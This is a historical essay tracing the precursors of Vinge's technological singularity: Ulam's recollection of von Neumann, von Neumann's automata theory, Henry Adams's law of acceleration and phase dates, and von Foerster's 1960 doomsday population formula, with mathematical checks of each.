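# Precursors of Vinge's singularity: von Neumann, Ulam, Good, Adams and hyperbolic growth

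## Vinge's thesis and the von Neumann remark behind the word "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's, that intelligence takes over technical progress, and people's models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, named the idea in the early 1980s. He gave its best-known statement in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

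Histories of the singularity usually name several precursors to Vinge. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, reportedly spoke of an approaching "singularity" before his death in 1957. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. The historian Henry Adams had proposed a "law of acceleration" for human history in 1904, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted world population with a formula that becomes infinite in 2026. These ideas sound alike, but finding out whether the writers meant the same thing requires comparing each part of Vinge's thesis with the older texts.

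Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made four claims that are worth keeping separate:

1. Technical progress is accelerating.
2. It will create greater-than-human intelligence.
3. That intelligence will create still greater intelligence, faster each time.
4. People cannot foresee what follows.

He took the first more or less for granted, as the central feature of the twentieth century. For the second he saw several routes: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and from that trend he inferred that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been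 promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003, in comments added to a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, he still thought the range reasonable.

The third claim rests on the speed of simulation. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, because each change has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can simulate the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations even faster would open a gap between itself and us like the one between us and animals, and it could work on building a better machine. The fourth claim follows from this gap. In a 2012 Wired interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, Vinge illustrated it by contrasting Mark Twain, who could understand the twenty-first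 century after a day or two of explanation, with a goldfish, which never could.

For Vinge, acceleration alone was not enough for a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote in 1993, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also allowed that such minds might never be built. In his 2003 comments, he gave what he by then considered the strongest argument against them, that people might build the hardware but never manage to organise it into anything superhuman. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best a software system can do grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Under this law, doubling hardware power every year would raise the best possible software performance by only a fixed amount each year.

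### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the confusion about forerunners comes from running together two kinds of fast growth.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every 100 years reaches 2 times its starting value after one century, 4 times after two, and about 1,000 times after ten. It becomes enormous but is still finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite stretch, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200. The formula for this case is

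x(t) = 200 / (200 − t),

with t in years and a starting value of 1. It gives 2 in year 100, 4 in year 150 and 8 in year 175. After the tenth doubling the quantity has passed 1,000 and about ten weeks remain. In year 200 the formula divides by zero. A date like that, at which a growth formula gives an infinite value, is a finite-time singularity.

An exponential quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year. In the hyperbolic example, feedback makes the percentage rise in proportion to the quantity, so doubling the quantity also doubles its percentage growth rate.

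Vinge called the change he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken literally, this describes a curve with no singular point. His third claim, that each step comes on a shorter time scale than the last, sounds more like hyperbolic growth, but shrinking steps don't guarantee a singularity at a finite date. Steps of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on) keep getting shorter, yet their sum grows past any limit. Whether there is a finite-time singularity depends on how quickly the steps shrink, which Vinge didn't specify.

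Vinge probably did not care whether anything became mathematically infinite. When Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite and asked what that meant for a culture, Vinge did not mention infinity in his answer. He said he had chosen the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2012 he expressed wariness of mathematical models of the future, some of which he found so seductive that people keep using them after recognising that they do not work. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005), a talk to a computing conference, he went through what can happen to exponential growth in real life, beginning with catastrophic collapse. So the word names his fourth claim. A formula that goes to infinity on a certain date may be interesting for other reasons, but it does not by itself express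 what Vinge meant.

### Ulam's sentence

The von Neumann remark comes from a single sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Stanislaw Ulam, a distinguished mathematician who had known von Neumann for twenty-five years, wrote the obituary for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, whose editors received it exactly a year after von Neumann died.

The sentence appears on the fifth page, among recollections of von Neumann's love of gossip, his skill as a committee chairman and his sense of humour. Just before it, Ulam reports that von Neumann once worried that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. He quotes von Neumann as saying that the "interests of humanity may change" and that entirely different things may occupy people's minds. Ulam then writes that one conversation "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes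 in how people live. Together, in his account, these make humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life in its familiar form would have to end.

That is very little evidence. Ulam does not say when in their long friendship the conversation took place, or which of them said what. He puts the neighbouring remark about humanity's interests in quotation marks but not this one, which suggests that he was summarising. He also writes that the conversation "centered" on progress that "gives" an appearance, and the shift to the present tense reads as if he were adding a thought of his own in 1958. The remark does not mention machines. Read with the sentence before it, it continues a worry about what people will care about once their way of life has changed.

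Vinge's 1993 account is firmer than this. He wrote that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" the sentence, and that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity". Von Neumann may have used the word, but it may equally be Ulam's.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, and both men knew it. A pole is a milder kind of singularity. The function 1/z has a pole at zero because its size grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. The hyperbolic curve above has a pole in year 200.

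An essential singularity is much worse behaved. The standard example is e^(1/z), again near zero. As z approaches zero through the positive real numbers, the function grows without bound. Through the negative reals it tends to zero, and along the imaginary axis it circles the origin for ever at distance 1. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Casorati and Weierstrass, any function with an isolated essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every complex value in every neighbourhood of that point, however small.

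This suits Ulam's sentence better than infinite growth does. Someone who knows only that a pole lies ahead can expect a very large number, but if they know only that an essential singularity lies ahead, they can't rule anything out. If the phrase is technical, it is a rather exact metaphor for Vinge's fourth claim and has nothing to do with a quantity becoming infinite on a date.

But the technical reading also has a weakness. The theorem depends on a function's behavior in every direction around the singularity, whereas history can approach from only one. Along a single line, a function can approach an essential singularity without behaving wildly. For example, e^(1/z) tends to zero as z approaches zero from the negative side. So even for a mathematician, the phrase is a loose metaphor. "Essential" can also mean "fundamental", and "some essential singularity" makes sense that way.

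Ulam's next page has evidence both for and against von Neumann having coined the phrase. Ulam recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", often one that only mathematicians could enjoy, so it is easy to imagine the phrase being his. Yet on the same page Ulam, clearly in his own voice, borrows another term from complex analysis. He says that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is the procedure by which the values of a function in one small region determine its values further out. The function is extended through a series of overlapping patches, and a singularity is a point that no patch can cover. The two images fit together so neatly, with forecasting as continuation and the singularity as the point where continuation fails,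 that one person may well have chosen both. That person would be Ulam, but the evidence is not conclusive.

Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that he tended to see historical events as too rational, possibly because of too much game theory. Expecting imminent disaster would have given von Neumann a simpler reason than superhuman intelligence to say, in the singularity remark, that human affairs could not continue as they were. This explanation is a guess, but it uses only ideas that Ulam mentions.

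### What von Neumann published

Von Neumann's own writing is a better guide to his views than the remark, and it suggests that they differed from Vinge's. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* described a "rapidly maturing crisis" and attributed it to the size of the Earth.

Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, better control and faster communication. Human reaction times and habits set the pace of most processes, so people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, across wider areas and in larger political and economic units. As long as there was room to expand, this growth absorbed the tensions that technology created. By the 1940s the room was running out. Even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small to be viable military units, and nuclear weapons then made every country too small. Acceleration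 continued, but its effects were now global, and no wider area remained to absorb them.

Von Neumann looked ahead to 1980 and expected nuclear energy that might be almost free, more automation, and deliberate control of the climate, which he thought might make the quarrels of the 1950s seem simple. He wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong. He thus plainly stated the first of Vinge's claims and part of the fourth, but not the second or third. He discussed computers as equipment for calculation, planning and industrial control. In another piece from the same period, *Defense in Atomic War*, he remarked that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, about a thousandfold in a decade. He drew no conclusion about machine minds from this exponential growth.

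A deeper disagreement concerns human speed. Von Neumann argues that technology spreads outward because people cannot speed up, but Vinge's third claim removes that limit, since the thinking that drives progress no longer happens at human speed. The 1955 essay's hopeful ending is also hard to reconcile with Ulam's sentence. The essay says that humanity has been through such tests before and seems to have an inborn ability to come through, given "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

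Von Neumann did come near Vinge's thesis in his work on the theory of automata. His 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* began from a puzzle. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a full description of B, plus the equipment to carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without loss of complexity, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

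His answer was a design on paper for a machine floating in a reservoir of elementary parts. One component, A, builds whatever an instruction describes. A second, B, copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the described machine, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes the whole assembly of A, B and C, the assembly builds a duplicate that contains the instruction and can do the same. If the instruction also describes another machine, F, the system reproduces and builds F as well. If a random change turns F into something else, the altered system still reproduces and passes the change on, like a mutation.

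In a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can only make simpler machines. Above that size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts. He also warned that all this would remain vague until someone properly defined complication, which he had not done.

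Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, calls this a precursor of the intelligence explosion and says that von Neumann came very close to stating it. The word "explosive" makes that reading natural, but the theory is about construction. It shows that a machine can make something more complex than itself, which had seemed impossible and which Vinge's third claim requires. In the theory, the improved description comes from outside or by accident, whereas Good's later argument depends on machines that design the improvements themselves. Von Neumann also didn't say how fast the process would go, or that it would speed up.

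No known evidence suggests that von Neumann and Ulam were discussing this theory when the word "singularity" came up. Ulam describes the automata work three pages after the singularity sentence and does not connect them. The same memorial issue has a separate article on the subject, Shannon's *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). Von Neumann's 1955 essay would have been a natural place to connect accelerating technology with machines that build better machines, but he did not do so.

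In 1993 Vinge wrote that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". The essay's notes list Ulam's obituary of von Neumann but nothing by von Neumann, so this judgement apparently rests on the one sentence, though von Neumann's 1955 essay supports it. Fifteen years later, in an interview that *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after his death, Vinge went further. He said that progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen unless someone makes or becomes something smarter than a human, which would mean that von Neumann had described the effect but not its cause.

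### Who chose the forerunners

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He said the word occurred to him because of black holes, which let out very few kinds of information. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met there, agreed with everything except the word, saying that the transition would be smooth and perfectly clear to someone who grows more intelligent along with the machines.

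The first printed use followed in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* records no earlier use. The passage quoted in the dictionary draws on physics rather than complex analysis. In it Vinge compares the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which nobody can see into.

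Vinge probably did not know Ulam's sentence when he chose the word. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* also quotes, he described the panel, then the *Omni* piece, then the NASA invitation of 1992 or 1993, for which he "tried to look at precursors", and at that point he brought up Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. This order suggests that he found the remark about ten years after choosing the word, though he does not quite say so, and he could have read the obituary earlier and forgotten it. If the order is right, the shared word is a coincidence that he noticed later and was generous enough to report.

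Later accounts have linked von Neumann to the singularity more closely than Ulam's text supports. In a 2008 question to Vinge, Orban described the singularity as a concept that von Neumann and Ulam had developed in the 1940s. Ulam's text gives no such date and summarises only one conversation, which is not enough to say that they developed the concept.

Vinge himself paired von Neumann with Good in 1993. He credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" and complained only that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Adams and von Foerster are not among the thirty sources of the NASA paper, which include *Dune* and several science fiction stories, or in the shorter notes to the *Whole Earth Review* version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge also didn't mention them when he talked with Kelly in 1995 or with Orban in 2008.

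Other people added Adams to the list of precursors. In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, a list of historical texts dated 2013, the philosopher Steinhart calls him "probably the first writer to describe a technological singularity" and says he was almost certainly the first to picture history as a curve approaching a vertical asymptote. Steinhart may not have been the first to add him. Steinhart and Muehlhauser each chose precursors that fit his own definition. Steinhart was collecting philosophies of ascending and often accelerating progress, so he also included Hegel and the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin. Muehlhauser was collecting arguments about dangerous machines, so his timeline includes Samuel Butler, Alan Turing and Good, but neither Adams nor Ulam's sentence. Neither list includes von Foerster's equation, so someone else must have added it to the precursors.

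## Henry Adams's law of acceleration and its dates

Henry Adams (1838–1918) was a historian, the grandson of one American president and great-grandson of another. Late in life he looked for a law governing the speed of history, and wrote two versions of it. The earlier one is chapter 34, dated 1904, of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. Yale Union, an art centre, reprints the chapter in full in its film notes, *In Comparison*.

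### Coal, steamships and a comet

Adams needed a countable measure of progress and chose coal, which he thought people in the nineteenth century had already agreed to use. He wrote that world coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He was counting output "in the form of utilized power", because a ton of coal gave three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings would multiply the power by 64, so on his figures the tonnage grew only 16 to 21 times.

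He tested the rate on ocean liners. In 1905 anyone could hire, for a small sum, the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure every ten years took him back to 234 horsepower in 1835, "which was accuracy enough for his purposes". As a formula, this is

P(t) = 30,000 × 2^((t − 1905)/10),

with t as the calendar year. The doubling time is constant, so the growth is exponential and has no singular point. The same formula gives a liner of the year 2000 about 22 million horsepower, which no ship has approached but which is still a finite number.

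Adams's doubling times for the period before 1820 were guesses. He proposed 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and, to save trouble, carried the same rate back to 1400. He wrote that the exact period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted".

Adams then offered a different rule, the "formula of squares", in which each century's attraction is the square of the previous century's. An attraction of 2 grows to 4 after one century, then to 16, 256 and 65,536. The number of doublings per century itself doubles, from one to two, four and eight, so this growth eventually overtakes any exponential. The attraction still remains finite at every date, because its percentage growth rate rises only in proportion to its logarithm, which is too slow to produce a finite-time singularity.

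The two rules are incompatible, since ten-year doubling multiplies power by about 1,000 in every century. Adams did not try to reconcile them. He preferred squares because they were "simple and convenient", and said that any other formula would do as well.

Adams attributed the acceleration to attraction. He thought coal, steam and electricity pull the mind towards them as the sun pulls a comet, more strongly as it comes closer. His favourite example, the comet of 1843, fell almost straight at the sun, swung round it through heat that should have destroyed it, and flew back the way it came. Newton's law gives a finite-time singularity for a body falling straight into a point mass, because its speed grows without limit and it arrives at a definite time. But a comet that misses the sun reaches a top speed and then slows down.

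Adams allowed for several endings. The mind might pass into a new equilibrium like the comet, burn up like a meteor in the atmosphere, or reach its limits of growth like a plant. He was more definite about the strain on people. He wrote that the average mind had already succumbed by 1850, and that if the movement went on for one more generation "it would require a new social mind". He also wrote that Americans who lived into 2000 would control unlimited power and would be "a sort of God" compared with anything nature had made before.

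### The phases of thought

Adams tried to put dates on this in an essay of January 1909, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". His brother Brooks first published it after Adams's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams took the word "phase" from the Yale physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the conditions under which forms of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can exist together. Adams admitted that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History", but he wanted the image of a substance that changes form suddenly at a critical point.

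In physics, pressure, temperature and volume fix that point. For history, Adams treated thought as the substance, replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume. He held that each force people master strengthens the attraction between nature and the mind, so that they master the next force sooner and eventually reach a change of phase. He gave no values for the three variables and said that finding them was a job for physicists.

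Adams therefore needed another way to get the dates. He first tried the comet as a model but gave it up because it accelerated too slowly. By his reckoning, society's power had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, and nothing falling towards the sun accelerates that quickly. So he returned to squares and supposed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's, as in 6, 36 and 1,296.

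He needed one phase of known length, and chose the mechanical phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, which he dated from 1600 to 1900. It ended, he thought, when radium upset the physicists as much as Galileo had upset the Church. The rest is arithmetic:

- The religious phase before 1600 lasted 300², or 90,000 years.
- The electric phase after 1900 would last √300, or about 17.5 years, ending in 1917.
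- The ethereal phase would last √17.5, a little over four years, ending in 1921, when thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

The last phase is named after the ether, the medium that physicists then thought filled space and carried light. Adams said that thinking in terms of ether meant thinking about thought itself, or pure mathematics and metaphysics.

Young (2001), in *Henry Adams*, a study of Adams's political ideas, calls the source of the square root "something of a mystery" and suspects that it came from Gibbs. A simpler explanation is that Adams took the square root of 300 to find the length of the next phase because he had squared 300 to find the length of the previous one.

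Adams also considered that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years, which would put the end in about 2025. He reached that date by adding a round century to a guess, so little should be read into its closeness to von Foerster's 2026 or its place within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. He left open what would follow. Thought might stop moving, in the long stationary period that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning to vapour.

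### Testing the arithmetic

The checks that follow are not Adams's own. They show that his dates depend on his having counted in years. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, which makes the electric phase 5 years long instead of 17. Here is the same rule in other units, always starting from a mechanical phase of 300 years that ends in 1900:

| Unit | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Thought reaches its limit |
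|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Days | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |

Physical laws avoid this problem by including a constant whose value changes with the units. Newton's inverse-square law, for example, predicts the same motion whether distance is measured in miles or metres. Adams's rule has no such constant, and nothing in history makes the year its natural unit.

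The dates depend just as much on when the mechanical phase ends. Adams thought a physicist might end it around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The phase would then have lasted 270 years and the next two about 16 and 4 years, so thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nearly two decades before he wrote the essay.

The rule also has no end date of its own. If each phase continues to last the square root of the one before, the phases last about 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. They shrink towards one year but never below it, so a hundred more phases would take more than a hundred years. The sequence ends in 1921 only because Adams chose to stop there. Earlier in the essay he lists two phases of substance beyond ether, space and hyperspace, which would have extended it to about 1925. The population formula of 1960, whatever its other faults, does give a finite date without anyone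 choosing where to stop.

The ten-year doubling of coal power is a better hypothesis because it can be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. World coal output was a little under 800 million tonnes in 1900 and is now around nine billion, roughly twelve times as much. That is between three and four doublings in about 125 years, while Adams's rate requires twelve. Adams was counting power rather than tonnes, but even on the generous assumption that each tonne now does ten times as much useful work as in 1900, the total is fewer than seven doublings. World energy use from all sources has grown perhaps fifteenfold over the same period, which is also far below Adams's rate. If coal tonnage had doubled every ten years, the world would have burned about three trillion tonnes in 2020 alone, roughly three times its known reserves.

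Adams wrote that fifty years earlier, science "took for granted that the rate of acceleration could not last". He attributed this view to mental inertia, but it was right about coal.

### How seriously Adams meant it

Adams attached disclaimers to his theory. In chapter 35 of the *Education* he says that he cared no more for his dynamic theory of history than for the kinetic theory of gas, but immediately adds that it would "verify or disprove itself within thirty years" and that by 1950 a mathematician should be able to plot humanity's orbit. He introduces the phase calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing".

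In the introduction to the 1919 volume, Henry's brother Brooks recalls that Henry loved paradox and liked to startle his guests, and that Brooks was never sure how much Henry believed of what he said. But he also describes Henry as "intensely serious" about his philosophy in his last years. Henry did submit the phase essay to the *American Historical Review*, according to Young, but the journal refused it. The essay appeared in November 1919, two years after the electric phase was due to end.

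In 1910 Adams privately printed *A Letter to American Teachers of History* and sent it to colleagues. He starts from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the energy available to do work in a closed system keeps falling, and asks what history teachers should do if the law also covers society and thought. This is hard to reconcile with the *Education*, where radium had shown force to be "inexhaustible". The two views are compatible if faster progress uses up the supply of available energy sooner, which is roughly how Hatch reads Adams in *History, Science, and Metaphor*.

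Shortly before he died, William James pointed out to Adams a gap in the *Letter*'s reasoning. James accepted that the second law sets an end point for history, but saw nothing in it that decides what happens before then. He wrote that a dinosaur's brain may have exchanged as much energy as a man's, but it could not write books. In 1952 the historian William Jordy, whom Hatch quotes, similarly complained that Adams argued as though each barrel from an ebbing oil well must be worse fuel than the last.

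Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, argues that Adams used the new physics to show that history is discontinuous and that its breaks cannot be averted or predicted from what came before. This is almost the reverse of the usual view, set by Jordy's book, of Adams as a disappointed patrician who turned to science for a rigid law of decline. Burich's best evidence is a letter of March 1900. Adams had worked out that history changed direction every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, but the changes since 1860 had been so violent that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". Burich comments that mathematicians call a point where a curve becomes infinite a "singularity".

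That word is Burich's, and he concedes that Adams may not have understood the mathematics. In the letter, Adams does imagine a break where a series stops working, which is closer to Vinge's idea than anything in the square-root calculations. But Burich's reading is hard to reconcile with the published texts. The *Education* describes the law of acceleration as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", and Adams had no need to calculate the dates 1917 and 1921 if he wanted to show that history is unpredictable.

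Other scholars disagree about whether Adams's physics was sound. Campbell, in *Academic Criticism on Henry Adams*, defends him against the critics Yvor Winters and Robert Spiller, saying that Adams merely followed the best science of his day to its logical conclusions. This is a fair defence of his interest in the second law, but physics in 1909 had no rule for taking the square root of a historical period. Hatch thinks the science fails but the metaphors partly succeed, especially that of the dynamo, an easily understood machine that produced a force nobody understood. Young calls the date of 1921 "manifestly nonsense" if taken literally, though he finds the idea that historical phases are getting shorter more plausible.

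Adams was probably serious about the question but much less serious about the numbers. He kept changing the formula but not his conclusion that power was growing faster than people's ability to understand it. His arithmetic failed, which leaves that conclusion unproved but does not refute it.

### Was Adams the first?

Steinhart claims that Adams was first both to conceive of a singularity and to depict it as a curve. Adams did draw such a curve, which runs nearly flat through the religious phase, bends after 1500, and then rises steeply. He described the twentieth century as the square of 1,296, "or what is equivalent to a straight line to infinity". But that square is 1,679,616, a finite number, and the line looks vertical only because the page is too small to show its slope.

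Steinhart's definition is also looser than Vinge's. He allows a singularity to be the point where the slope of an accelerating curve passes one. An ordinary exponential curve has such a point, and its date depends on the scale of the axes. His edited version of Adams's essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (2011), paraphrases Adams's prose, which he calls "almost completely unreadable", and adds headings and tables. These changes make the theory easier to follow, and perhaps tidier than Adams left it.

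Hatch points out that the inventor Nikola Tesla also used physics to measure humanity's motion. Tesla's article of June 1900 treated mankind as a mass pushed by a force, with an energy equal to half the mass times the square of its velocity. Tesla saw no practical limit ahead, whereas Adams expected a break.

The best evidence for Adams as a forerunner of Vinge is a passage without any arithmetic. Adams imagines an ape of a hundred thousand years ago wondering what its kind might become. The ape would want to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but it "could have felt no conscious wish to become a mathematician", because that wish required a kind of mind it lacked. Vinge used a goldfish to make much the same point about unforeseeability a century later.

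Adams's theory includes no machine that thinks and no intelligence that sets out to build a better one. His dynamos and liners supply power, and the "new social mind" belongs to people whom that power has changed. Samuel Butler, an earlier writer on Steinhart's list, came closer on this point. Around 1870 he was already arguing that machines would become a form of life far superior to human beings.

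## Von Foerster's population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

Unlike Adams's phases, the 1960 population formula contains an end date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that human population would "approach infinity" on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Mora and Amiot were his students.

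### From cooperation to infinity

The authors start with an idealised population whose members all have the same chances of reproducing and dying. If N is the number of members and a is the birth rate minus the death rate, then

dN/dt = aN.

They call a the "productivity" of an individual. If it is constant, the population grows exponentially.

In most real environments productivity falls as the population grows, because animals compete for food. The usual equation for this, a = a0 − a1N, gives the logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a population of a0/a1. Biologists had fitted this curve to fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

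Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they communicate. Animals that can't do so are stuck in a contest where one's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and if everyone joins, humanity becomes in effect one player in a two-person game against nature. More people then make a stronger player, so productivity should rise with numbers. The authors proposed a = a0 N^(1/k), which turns the first equation into

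dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k).

Collecting the N terms on one side and integrating gives

k N^(−1/k) = a0 (t0 − t), and so N = K/(t0 − t)^k, with K = (k/a0)^k.

The date t0 is the constant of integration. When k is 1, each person's share of the Earth, 1/N, shrinks by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, t0, when the population becomes infinite. Growth that reaches infinity on a finite date is called hyperbolic, and any positive value of k produces it.

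Von Foerster and his coauthors called t0 "doomsday" and referred in passing to "the interesting singularity supposed to occur" at that time. When k equals 1, this singularity is a pole, whereas Ulam wrote of an essential singularity.

### The fit and the Friday

To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, taken from encyclopedias, almanacs and demographers' tables. They left out any that seemed to have been copied from another. A least-squares fit gave:

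- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical (root mean square) deviation was about 7 percent. K is the population the formula gives one year before 13 November 2026, 179 billion.

Von Foerster and his coauthors had introduced productivity as a "weak" function of population size, which would make 1/k small. But k came out at about 1, a more surprising result than they acknowledged, since it means that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, an online mathematics lesson, have students check whether the exponent is small, and it isn't. The physicist Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, built a theory on the same relation, with growth depending on the square of population.

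By the paper's general equation, the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the years left until 13 November 2026, or 0.503 of them for k = 0.990. The paper prints 0.445, which does not follow from the equation and is probably a slip. The corrected fraction gives a doubling time of 34 years in 1960 and 5.5 years in 2016. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives about 30 and 5 years, which are closer to the results from 0.445.

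The decimal 0.87 gives the day, since 0.87 × 365 is 317.6 and 13 November is the 317th day of the year. But a hundredth of a year is more than three and a half days, so the same decimal fits every date from 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the choice a joke and pointed to the error of 5.5 years in the small print. That error stretches from May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days. Even this range assumes that population really follows the formula, since it measures only how closely the data fix t0.

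Von Foerster and his coauthors were more impressed by how estimates of the date had converged. They calculated that, with the population figures of his time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, which gave 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They took this as a sign that the assumption about communication must fail somewhere in the remote past.

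### What was joke and what was argument

Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, did not explain the trick. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. In print they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". By their formula, the world's land would hold one person per square metre only about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

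*Science* sent von Foerster a letter that it planned to publish. He took it for serious criticism and wrote a withering reply, but learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply.

Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, as TIME reported at the time in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless models that assume stability were, and to get people to act on population before finite resources forced them to. Rocha was answering Javier Birchenall's 2026 article in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, which he thought had missed the humour.

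In the population debate of the 1950s, optimists said technology would always feed everyone, and pessimists said it would not. Von Foerster and his coauthors sided with the optimists about food. Population had stayed close to the curve through two thousand years of technical revolutions, so food had evidently kept up. They thought this made matters worse, because hunger would never stop the growth.

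Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control that would keep population constant as a thermostat does temperature. The population could be held at any level, provided births equalled deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They listed methods then being suggested, including taxes on larger families, other legislation and space travel, though they regretted that space travellers could not be issued a re-entry permit. They did not say which method they preferred.

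MacEachern asks whether von Foerster and his co-authors had birth control or coercion in mind, and offers one exchange of letters as evidence. In November 1960 a pregnant housewife in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that women like her would soon solve the problem if the law let them choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### The formula against the census

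The column of formula values below follows from the fitted constants. The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The formula's estimates were too low for about 35 years, which kept the dispute alive. In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from correspondents including Robertson, Bond and colleagues (*Doomsday*, 1961), with a reply from von Foerster and his students. The demographer Ansley Coale joined the dispute that June. The underlying disagreement was about method. Demographers work from birth and death rates for each age group, while von Foerster's side relied on one equation for the whole species.

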